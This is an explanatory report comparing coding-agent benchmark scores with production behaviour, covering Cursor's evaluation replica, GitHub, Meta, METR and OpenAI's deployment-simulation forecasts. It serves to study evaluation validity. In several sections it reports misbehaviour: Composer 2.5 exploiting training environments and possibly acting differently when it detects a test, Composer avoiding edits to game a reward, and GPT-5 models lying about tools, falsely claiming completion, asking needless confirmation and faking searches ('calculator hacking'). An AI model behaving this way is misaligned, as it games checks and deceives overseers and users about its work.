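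Time limits also apply to single model requests and to grading. In Epoch AI's comparison of hosting companies, a few model responses exceeded the default ten-minute limit for a single request. In Liu and Han's study, the grader usually ran out of time on two scikit-learn tasks, so most configurations had no score for them. Liu and Han also excluded attempts in which the grader had started its tests while the agent was still working.

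Anthropic has noticed pass rates fluctuating with the time of day, probably because server response times change with traffic and outages. This evidence is anecdotal, and Anthropic has not measured the size of the effect. A model's developer can avoid it by reserving hardware for evaluations, but outside evaluators usually share servers with other customers. Anthropic suggests running public evaluations at several times of day and on several days, and averaging the results.

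## How is a replica of the production system built, and where does it still differ?

The harness comparisons leave out a product's own servers, but Cursor includes its servers by running its evaluations in a replica of its production system. In its March 2026 report on Composer 2, Cursor says it has "high confidence" that the model's behavior there is "an exact replication of what our end users see".

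### From a checkpoint to a score

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. To evaluate one, Cursor reserves an inference deployment, which is a group of servers that will run the checkpoint. Cursor's software automatically moves GPUs to the deployment. The deployment then receives the checkpoint from the training cluster, which may be in another part of the world.

The model has about a trillion parameters, so copying all of it for each upload would be slow. During training, Cursor sends only the changes since the last upload, which come to a few gigabytes. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, the company that runs the model during training, says the receiving servers end up with bit-for-bit identical weights, usually in under a minute.

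Each evaluation job also gets a *pinned* version of the production backend and client, so both stay at one release even if Cursor updates the product. If two checkpoints run with the same pinned release, a harness update cannot explain a difference in their scores. Cursor can also keep the checkpoint fixed and try a new harness or system prompt.

Every task starts in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The machines run on Anyrun, the internal platform that also runs Cursor's cloud agents, and each can hold a full development environment, including a browser. Cassano says ordinary containers do not imitate a developer's computer well enough.

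Cursor then loads the codebase, sends the task and lets the agent work. It runs the whole benchmark several times to reduce noise, and records tokens, latency and cost as well as accuracy.

### How the agent gets its tools

Tools that read files or run commands have to act on the task's own machine, so each machine starts with a shared library of tools that other programs can call remotely. The caller sends a tool's name and arguments, and the library runs the tool and returns the result.

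Some tools also need services outside the machine, such as semantic search, which finds code from a description in ordinary language using an index of the codebase and a model that Cursor trained for the purpose. For training, Cursor supplies these tools from its shadow deployment, the private copy of the backend. Because the copy runs the production code, Cursor does not have to write an imitation of each tool. The copy also keeps the large bursts of requests that training sends away from live users. Evaluation jobs use the pinned production backend, and Cursor does not say whether this shares any servers with the shadow deployment.

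Leaving out these services can lower an agent's score in a test. AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer* (2025), a talk by Lee Robinson of Cursor, reports that semantic search raised the original Composer's score on questions about codebases by a relative 23.5%. The effect on finished coding tasks may be much smaller, since an agent can often find the right file with an ordinary text search. Composer had also trained with semantic search, and it benefited more than most other models.

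Dzhulgakov similarly advises other companies that train agents to clone their production environment and call it directly, because repackaging it to run on someone else's platform is difficult and introduces differences.

### Why the network proxy is transparent

In Cursor's system, a task's machine can reach the internet only through Anygress, a *proxy* (intermediate server) that enforces rules about requests and removes sensitive headers. A proxy's address usually goes in environment variables, which are settings that programs can read. A program that ignores those settings may bypass the proxy or lose its connection. An agent that lists the variables can also see that its traffic goes through a proxy.

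Anygress redirects the connections themselves, so programs connect as they would on any other computer. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt a request before it can inspect the contents. It does this by answering in place of the website with its own security certificate. Cursor makes every machine trust the issuer of that certificate at startup, because programs would otherwise report a security error.

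An agent could still find the proxy by checking who issued the certificate. Software that keeps its own list of trusted issuers may refuse to connect, and the proxy may block a request that would succeed from a developer's laptop. The test is probably more realistic for cloud agents, because they run on the same platform.

### Where training differs on purpose

Cursor changes some tools during training, for example by checking arguments more strictly so that the model learns to make precise calls. If a tool expects the number 20 and the model sends the text "20", a production tool might convert the text, while the training version returns an error. Pass rates measured with the strict tools would probably underestimate those in production, because some calls that the product accepts would fail.

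Cursor also removes certain tools to make the model easier to steer. It does not explain why this helps, but a model that practises with different sets of tools may learn to rely on the list it receives instead of on habit. However, it also gets less practice with the full set that users have. A score from such an environment could also be very inaccurate, since Fan and colleagues found that removing tools lowered one model's score by 23 points and did not lower another's.

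Varying the tools does not fully prevent the model from calling unavailable ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a further correction. When the model calls an unavailable tool, the training software inserts a reminder that lists the available tools and calculates how the reminder changes the model's probabilities for that message. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the reminder. The model can therefore learn from an error that barely affects the final reward because hundreds of good calls surround it.

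The machines used in training also contain stand-ins for real services. *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* (Jain, Warner and Zhai) describes how Cursor prepares the machines. One agent reads a codebase and proposes ten commands that should work if the project is correctly installed, along with the output they should produce. A second agent receives three of the commands and tries to make them run. It may invent missing files or create fake database tables, and in one case it set up a mock user so that an application would start. If it fails five times, Cursor discards the environment.

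This procedure probably leaves the training set with too few projects that are hard to install. It may also reward code that works with a fake database table but would fail with a company's real data. Neither problem is unique to training, because Cursor's cloud agents set up users' projects in a similar way.

Composer 2.5 found ways to exploit its training environments. In some tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party library's interface. When a developer asks for a new feature, the codebase has no traces of an earlier version to recover.

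According to Cassano, the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks that might earn a better reward. Evaluations use the production versions of the tools but run on the same platform as training. A checkpoint that has learned to recognize the platform could use the same tricks in an evaluation and behave differently on a developer's laptop. Cassano gives no rates, so the size of this effect is unknown. Naman Jain, who led Cursor's audit of retrieved fixes, says that models changing their behavior under evaluation is an open problem, and warns that hiding Git history and restricting internet access may not fix it.

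### How exact is the replication?

The Composer 2 report does not compare the same tasks in the replica and in production, so the claim of "exact replication" is based on how Cursor built the system. Even two runs in the same replica will differ, so the claim cannot be literally true of a single attempt. It is more reasonably read as meaning that the agent has the same chance of success in the replica as it would for a user in the same situation.

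Even on that reading, the average result can differ. Let $s$ be a starting situation, including the request, the conversation so far, the project and the machine. If $q(s)$ is the share of work that starts in that situation and $p(s)$ is the agent's chance of success there, the pass rate is

$$R = \sum_s q(s)\,p(s)$$

Copying the software helps make the agent's success rate in each situation, $p(s)$, the same in the test and the product, but the share of work done in each situation, $q(s)$, depends on what developers do. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of new conversations and 50% of resumed ones, and 30% of production work happens in resumed conversations. Its production pass rate is $0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 50 = 57\%$. Testing only new conversations would give 60%, even in a replica that reproduced each of them perfectly.

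The table shows what Cursor's design secures and what can still change.

| Part of the system | What the replica fixes | What can still differ in production |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One checkpoint's weights | Load on the servers, later checkpoints |
| Client and backend | One release of each | Live experiments, later releases |
| Tools | The production code | Index contents, web results, outages |
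| Machine | The platform behind cloud agents | Developers' own computers, files and rules |
| Conversation | A prepared first request | Old or resumed sessions, changes of model, replies |

Two copies of a model with identical weights can still produce different output. Computers round numbers during arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Composer 2 sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called *experts*, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones it chooses. Dzhulgakov says this can ruin a training run but usually averages out in benchmark scores. That is plausible and fits Bjarnason and colleagues' finding that small numerical differences can make individual attempts diverge.

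Latency is harder to copy. The evaluation deployment has its own GPUs, so other users' requests presumably do not slow it down as they would in production. Composer 2 also has extra layers that predict several tokens ahead to speed up responses in production. Cursor does not say whether the evaluation deployment uses them. If they are not used, accuracy should barely change, but the measured latency would be higher than in production. Cursor has even less control when it tests models from OpenAI or Anthropic, because it cannot copy their weights to its own deployment.

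### Sessions and personal settings

Cursor starts each CursorBench task with a fresh environment and an initial prompt, but developers often continue an old conversation and may switch models halfway through. Heule and Katz explain that Cursor then loads the new model's own prompts and tools, but the history still contains the previous model's calls to a different set of tools. Cursor adds instructions telling the new model that it is taking over and should not call those older tools. It has also tried summarising the conversation at the switch, which can lose important details. A bug in any of these steps would not appear in a test that uses one model throughout.

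The replica also differs from developers' own machines. Anyrun's virtual machines closely match what a cloud agent uses, but many developers run Cursor on Windows or macOS, with their own extensions and credentials. They also write rules and "skills", which are files of instructions for particular kinds of work.

Cursor tests some of these conditions separately. It has one evaluation for following users' rules and skills and another for mid-task interruptions. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Robinson describes tests in which the model must work out what the user wants when the context contains perhaps 50 skill files. These tests narrow the gap with production only for conditions that Cursor's staff thought to include.

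### Experiments, indexes and rare faults

Cursor's live experiments give different users different versions of the harness, so there may be no single production configuration to copy. Five independent experiments with two versions each would spread users over $2^5 = 32$ combinations, and a pinned release with one group of settings would match only one of them. Heule and Katz do not say how many experiments run at once, and most combinations may perform almost identically.

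Even when the code is pinned, the data it reads can change, including web pages and the codebase index. Cursor says that reusing a teammate's index on the largest codebases cut the wait for a first search from hours to seconds. A developer without a teammate's index might start work before search is ready, while a benchmark can prepare the index before the task begins. If a test restores an old codebase but searches a newer index, the search could return files that don't exist on the task's machine.

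Outside services can fail too. Heule and Katz keep separate error categories for timeouts and for outages at the vendors behind tools such as web search, and their team receives alerts when errors rise above the normal rate for a given tool and model. They say Cursor can detect many bugs only at scale. If a bug affects one session in 10,000, an evaluation with 1,500 attempts has only about a 14% chance of encountering it, even if the evaluation runs a perfect copy of the software.

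### How quickly a pinned version ages

Cursor can release a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues. It tests each one on CursorBench and other evaluations before release, so its engineers have current results. But a published score may be for a combination of model and harness that users no longer have.

Changes to the prompt and harness can complicate comparisons between models. Cursor's *Présentation de Grok 4.7* lists a score of 51.8% on CursorBench 4.0 for Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting. According to LLM Reference, a site that collects model results, Fable 5.2 scored 60.0% on the same version, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 says that Cursor attributes part of that score to improvements in the prompt and harness. Some of the 8.2-point gain may therefore not come from the model. To measure the model's share, Cursor would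 have to pin one harness release and run both models with it.

Public benchmarks require other departures from production. Cursor put "please solve this github issue" before each SWE-bench Multilingual task, and for Terminal-Bench it added instructions about where to put files. The stricter harness that kept agents from looking up fixes also differed from production. CursorBench doesn't need such restrictions, because its tasks come mostly from Cursor's private codebase.

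### Later models and outside evaluators

Cursor's later announcements report no test of the replica against production either. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from deeplearning.ai, says Composer 2.5 followed the Composer 2 training recipe, and Cursor's own announcement of the model describes no change to the replica.

Copying production may since have become more complicated. Cursor is now part of SpaceX, and its *Composer* product page carries the notice "Cursor is now Grok Build". Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes training on examples from several harnesses, and the next model, Grok 4.7, was also trained for a harness called Grok Bot. A replica of the Cursor client and backend can be used to test how such a model performs in Cursor, but each of the other products would need its own replica.

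Outside evaluators can run Cursor's agent on their own machines or in Cursor's cloud, using a software kit that Cursor says uses "the same code path as the product", so they don't have to rebuild the backend. Benchmark publishers such as Artificial Analysis already do this. However, the runs appear to use Cursor's live service, and the kit's guide describes no way to pin a backend release, so a rerun a month later could test a different system.

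The guide also says that prompts and tool definitions stay constant across models, so that evaluators can compare models without changes in the harness affecting the results. Heule and Katz, however, write that Cursor customises both for each model in the product. It gives OpenAI's models a patch-based editing tool and Anthropic's models one that replaces text, because each model was trained with that format, and it writes different prompts even for different versions of a model. If the guide is literally correct, the kit does not give every model the harness that Cursor's users get. If the kit uses the product's customised harnesses, a difference in scores between two models partly reflects how well Cursor has adapted its harness to each.

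## Do offline scores agree with what developers experience?

Even a perfect replica of production gives misleading scores if its tasks are unrepresentative or its grader makes mistakes. For example, a test that sends only one message cannot show how the agent responds when a developer corrects it.

### How Cursor chooses its tasks

Cursor built CursorBench to make evaluation tasks and grading more realistic. A tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it. Cursor uses the request as the task and the committed code as the reference solution. The requests come from Cursor's own engineers, and Jain says Cursor refreshes the tasks every few months.

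In the version of its benchmark that Cursor used for Composer 2, the median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Larger changes give an agent more places to go wrong, so they can reveal differences between models that do equally well on small fixes. Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, which Cursor considers misleadingly close.

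CursorBench's task descriptions are typically no more than a third as long as those in the public benchmarks, and they test whether the model can work out what the developer wants. In one task, a developer complains of a "failed after 3 attempts" error although the second and third attempts succeeded, and asks the agent to check the logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a build tool that keeps an old error in memory between attempts. A longer description that pointed to the build tool would remove most of the difficulty. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, mentions a task that consists of an error trace and the word "fix", and another that names the wrong module as the cause to test whether the model objects.

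Short requests are harder to grade because several solutions may be correct, and unit tests written for one of them can reject the others. Cursor therefore uses agents as graders. Jain describes the agents' scoring as reliable but doesn't report how often they agree with human reviewers.

Real requests can still be an unrepresentative sample. Cursor's engineers work on a coding product and may phrase requests differently from other developers. Starting from committed code also leaves out requests that the developer abandoned, which may include the agent's worst failures. Cursor has also added harder problems over time, so 181 lines is not the size of a typical request. In a benchmark that Meta built from its own developers' requests, the median change was 39 lines.

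### The current scores

CursorBench has reached version 4.1. Version 3 started with editing, refactoring and bug-fixing, and later updates added planning, code review and instruction following. Version 4.0 added longer problems, and 4.1 changed the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. These are some of the results on Cursor's leaderboard:

| Model and reasoning setting | Score (%) | Average cost per task |
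|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4 | $10.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 61.3 | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58.1 | $11.88 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 53.4 | $4.26 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 48.6 | $10.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum | 48.4 | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 40.9 | $7.60 |
| Grok 4.7, low | 31.5 | $2.73 |

The reasoning setting can affect scores as much as the choice of model. Grok 4.7 scores 17 points higher at its highest setting than at its lowest, so a developer who uses the low setting gets a much weaker agent than the model's best score suggests. Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful but gives no margins of error.

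Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. The older Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on an earlier version, well above any score on the current list, presumably because the tasks were easier.

### Does CursorBench follow Cursor's live metrics?

Jain claims that CursorBench rankings follow developers' experience more closely than public benchmarks do. The evidence is a chart comparing both kinds of ranking with Cursor's online metrics. Jain describes those metrics only as proxies for interaction and output quality, and gives no definitions, sample sizes or correlation.

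A correlation would need a margin of error too, because such comparisons usually cover few models. With eight models, for example, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.94. Jain also doesn't say whether Cursor assigned models to users at random for this comparison. If developers chose their own, they may have given the hardest work to the strongest models, which would make those models look worse.

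The choice of benchmark can change which model ranks higher. In Cursor's harness, GPT-5.2 scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.5 on CursorBench but 5.5 points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual. A published live comparison of the two models would have been a useful test of Jain's claim.

Jain also points out that CursorBench separates leading models more widely, but wide separation doesn't make a benchmark valid. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes an agent that builds benchmarks automatically, revising each one until stronger models beat weaker ones, and explains that the result may reflect quirks of the models used to check it. Cursor could unintentionally introduce a similar bias if it kept the tasks that confirmed its engineers' opinions of the models.

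Cursor sells the product and has a stake in some of the ranked models. When Jain published the claim, those were Cursor's own Composer models. The current list has no Composer entry, but it includes Grok, which Cursor develops with its owner, SpaceX. The best Grok result ranks 22nd of 53 entries, so the leaderboard doesn't obviously favor Cursor's owner.

Composer's results are harder to interpret. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model, Kimi K2.5, on CursorBench, but only 9 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and 14 on Terminal-Bench. Its successor, Composer 2.5, placed third on several independent benchmarks but first on CursorBench at default settings, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor trained these models for its own harness and its users' kinds of work, so the higher CursorBench scores may reflect a real advantage for those users. They could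 also come from training on tasks that resemble CursorBench more than they resemble other people's work.

Outsiders cannot easily settle this. Epoch AI lists CursorBench results but copies them from Cursor's leaderboard instead of running the tasks. The chart dates from version 3, and Cursor's page for version 4.1 contains no new comparison with live metrics.

### How an agent can improve a live metric without improving

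Jackson and colleagues report that, in a randomised comparison, an updated Composer 1.5 raised the persistence of edits by 2.28%, lowered dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% and cut latency by 10.3%. They do not give sample sizes or margins of error.

Such metrics can reward the wrong behavior. While training on live signals, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. The share of code that users keep has the same weakness, since an agent could raise it by attempting only safe edits. Cursor looks for consistent movement across several metrics partly because of problems like this.

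### Removing semantic search, offline and live

Cursor's *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain) reports both offline and live results for removing semantic search from its agent. The offline test compared agents with and without the tool on Cursor Context Bench, a set of questions with known answers about codebases. The live test was randomised, and both groups of users had the same model, but only one group's agent had semantic search.

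| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline accuracy on codebase questions | 12.5% higher with the tool on average; 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model |
| Live code retention, all codebases | 0.3% higher with the tool |
| Live code retention, codebases of at least 1,000 files | 2.6% higher with the tool |
| Live dissatisfied follow-ups | 2.2% more without the tool |

Semantic search helped in both the offline and live tests, but the live effects were much smaller. Heule and colleagues attribute this to the live test covering every request, including many that needed no search. The results for large codebases support their explanation. If the tool made no difference on smaller codebases, large ones would need to make up only about 12% of the code in the test to produce the overall figure (0.3 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 0.12).

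Offline and production outcomes also differ. An agent that can't find the answer to an offline question fails, but in production the developer can name the right file, and the resulting code may still stay in the codebase. So multiplying the offline result by the share of requests that need search does not give the live result.

A small live effect also takes an enormous sample to detect. Suppose users keep 80% of edits, and the tool raises that by a relative 0.3%, to 80.24%. If each edit is an independent observation, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

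$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.0024^2} \approx 440{,}000$$

No offline benchmark has nearly that many tasks. Heule and colleagues don't report how many edits they measured, and no outside group has repeated the experiment.

GitHub found a different benefit when it added semantic search to its Copilot coding agent. *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that tasks took 2% less time, with no change in quality. This is what we would expect if the agent had been making up for the missing tool by working longer.

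### GitHub's live experiments

GitHub tests changes on benchmarks before trying them on users, and *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports results from both stages for one change. Copilot's command-line agent used to number every line of a file it read, although its editing tools no longer needed the numbers. Removing them cut model costs by roughly 5% on benchmarks and about 3% in a live experiment. The live figure is the daily cost per user, so it also depends on how much people use the agent and what they ask it to do.

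Another change passed the initial offline tests but failed with users. GitHub had shortened the instructions for launching helper agents by about half. The new wording made some independent helpers run one after another instead of at the same time. GitHub stopped the live experiment, wrote a test for this behavior and corrected the instructions.

Tighter instructions for file tools had worked well in GitHub Copilot's code-review product, but they raised costs in GitHub's command-line agent.

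Offline and live figures often measure different things. When GitHub cut the default tools in its editor agent from 40 to 13, success rates on two benchmarks rose by 2 to 5 points, and responses arrived 400 milliseconds sooner in a live test. Faster responses don't confirm that users' tasks succeeded more often. In another live test, making the command-line agent more selective about using helpers reduced tool failures per session by 23%, and GitHub found no loss of quality. It doesn't name the quality metrics or give confidence intervals, so a small loss remains possible.

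### Would maintainers merge code that passes?

The best independent evidence about graders comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR paid four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to merge them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

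To allow for inconsistent reviewing, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the automated scores on average (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

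Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug. Models with similar test results can also differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

The share of an agent's passing work that is useless to developers may be less than half. The models had one attempt and couldn't respond to a review, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks. A developer working on a private project may have lower standards than an open-source maintainer, and newer models may write cleaner code.

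Graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Some tests required details the task never mentioned, which lowers scores, and others checked too little, which raises them. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro.

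*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) adds reviews written by a language model to the usual tests, to try to capture more of what users notice. The reviews cover the whole trajectory, including how the agent follows instructions, recovers from mistakes and communicates.

### Meta's benchmark from real requests

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta turns its developers' requests to a coding assistant into a benchmark called Harvest. Each task uses the exact words a developer typed. Meta removes the resulting change from the current version of its codebase and asks an agent to do the work again. It cannot restore an old copy of the codebase instead, because its search services index only recent code and its tools expire. Meta then checks the agent's solution with tests that fail without the original change.

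Five models attempted 132 tasks three times each, and their average pass rates ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about a percentage point of one another, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind. Jha and colleagues recommend relying on the gap between those two groups rather than the order of the top three.

Their filters reduced tens of thousands of code changes to those 132 tasks. The filters dropped ambiguous requests, work that tests cannot check, conversations with more than one developer message, and requests that named the finished change, since an agent could look it up in Meta's internal tools. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining tasks are probably cleaner and better specified than ordinary work. Harvest provides a way to obtain realistic tasks, but they did not compare its scores with live results,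 so their work does not establish whether the scores predict developers' experience.

### Users' ratings compared with benchmarks

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra et al., 2025) compares offline scores with what developers experience. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and OpenHands, the company behind the harness of that name, randomly assigned conversations on the OpenHands platform to different versions of the agent. The study covered over 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, who could rate the agent from one to five stars after each piece of work. The median session contained ten user messages, which a single-message benchmark cannot reproduce.

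Only about 5% of sessions received a rating. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict ratings from features such as the user's tone and whether the agent pushed code to the project. For each version of the agent, they estimated the average rating as

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}})$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average real rating, each $\bar{f}$ is an average predicted rating, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the predictions receive. If the unrated sessions appear to have gone worse than the rated ones, the estimate goes down.

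With 150 real ratings per version, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4's advantage over Claude 3.7 Sonnet was −4.0% to 11.8%. Adding predicted ratings narrowed the interval to 2.0% to 8.1%. The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, which is doubtful because people who left ratings sent more messages.

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users rated it 7.8% lower. When Chen and colleagues matched sessions to the benchmarks by type of work, users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 in four of the seven categories. The largest reversal was in writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9% lower.

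Across the seven categories, the correlation between benchmark differences and rating differences was 0.66 for the two Claude models and −0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. With only seven points, both figures are compatible with no relationship, and some categories had as few as 35 ratings. The overall preference for Claude Sonnet 4 is firmer evidence, because it comes from a randomised comparison and was statistically significant. But it concerns one pair of 2025 models in one harness, and a star rating may also reflect speed or tone, which the benchmarks were not designed to measure.

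## Can replaying recorded sessions predict how a new model will behave?

Ratings and live experiments measure a new model only after some users have it. A company can get an earlier estimate by taking conversations that people had with its current model and having the new model write the next reply. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation* and published its results in June 2026. Unlike traffic mirroring, the method doesn't use live requests.

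Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They mainly forecast how often the model would misbehave in ChatGPT conversations, for example by inventing a tool's result. A separate test using recorded sessions of the Codex coding agent also measured misbehavior. Neither test measured whether the model's code worked.

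### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user sent GPT-5.2 three messages and received three replies. If OpenAI randomly selects the third message, it keeps the conversation through that message and deletes GPT-5.2's reply to it. The candidate model, GPT-5.4, then writes a new reply.

Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the new reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, using a fixed prompt for each. These include disallowed content, such as hate speech, and misleading actions, such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done. An automated audit also searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed.

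The forecast for the new model is the share of replies that contain a given misbehavior. OpenAI freezes the forecast and the grading prompts. After the release, it runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

Each replay stops after one reply, so it cannot show how users would adapt to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the estimates.

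The forecasts used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The data excluded business accounts, Codex, API requests and conversations with attached files. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave for developers who paste a whole project into ChatGPT or work in an agent.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

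Williams and colleagues compared simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that had previously made models misbehave. The other assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one.

Simulation did well at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Over three releases, the rate of a given kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

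Part of the gap comes from the extremism category. The challenging prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models, so they gave no prediction for extremism, and Williams and colleagues counted this as wrong in all three releases. Without extremism, simulation scores 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 of 10. When extremism and the smaller changes are both included, simulation scores 20 of 27 and the challenging prompts score 16 of 27.

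OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15. Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even rough predictions would correlate strongly because some kinds of misbehavior are hundreds of times more common than others.

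These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

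The method's best result is its forecast for lying about tools, because the rate more than tripled and simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. For fabricated facts, the old rate would have been a much better guess than the simulation's forecast.

Over all 20 categories, simulation had no advantage over assuming the old rate. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ against the observed rate $\theta$ with

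$$-\big[\theta \log p + (1-\theta)\log(1-p)\big]$$

which is lower the more probable the forecast made the observed outcome. Simulation had the better score in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better).

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate with a smaller error than GPT-5.2's rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the two models' rates differed by a factor of at least 1.5. But by definition, GPT-5.2's rate is off by at least that factor in all 11, and nobody can identify these categories before release.

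A company deciding whether to release a model would have to work from the forecasts. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those categories and in the opposite direction in the other three. Comparing the two models' simulated rates, as Williams and colleagues did in their test of direction, should work better because any constant bias in the simulation would cancel out.

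The timing also weakens the evidence a little. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and they did not significantly outperform either simpler method. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but the team later corrected a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, and the result became much weaker (p = 0.047). The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

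### The calculator error

In *calculator hacking*, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught this before the release, although this is only one example and they already knew what had happened.

The simulation-based forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have given a closer estimate, too low by a factor of about 3.

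There are two possible sources for such an error. People may have asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or the simulation may have run GPT-5.4 differently from ChatGPT. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Let $F$ be the forecast, made by running GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations. Let $S$ be the simulated rate when GPT-5.4 runs on its own conversations, and $P$ the rate in production. Then

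$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{S}{P}$$

$F$ and $S$ differ only in the source of the conversations, so $F/S$ measures the error from the inputs. $S$ and $P$ involve the same model and the same kind of conversation, so $S/P$ measures the error from the test environment. These errors can cancel out. If the inputs doubled a forecast and the environment halved it, $F/P$ would be 1 and the forecast would look perfect.

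The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold calculator error (21 ÷ 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. They do not explain why calculator hacking was affected so badly. Calculator hacking depends on the browser tool, so a difference in how the simulation offered or ran that tool could have made it rarer.

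This is a reason for anyone testing a coding agent to get the tools and settings right before worrying about whether last month's requests are out of date. The GPT-5 releases were fairly similar to one another, though, and outdated requests might matter more for a model with major new abilities, since people would start asking it for different things.

Older recordings can also be misleading even when the model has not changed. In the median category, the misbehavior rate varied more from week to week within one release than between successive releases. OpenAI was also changing system prompts during those weeks, so changes in traffic may not be the only cause. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones might have been better.

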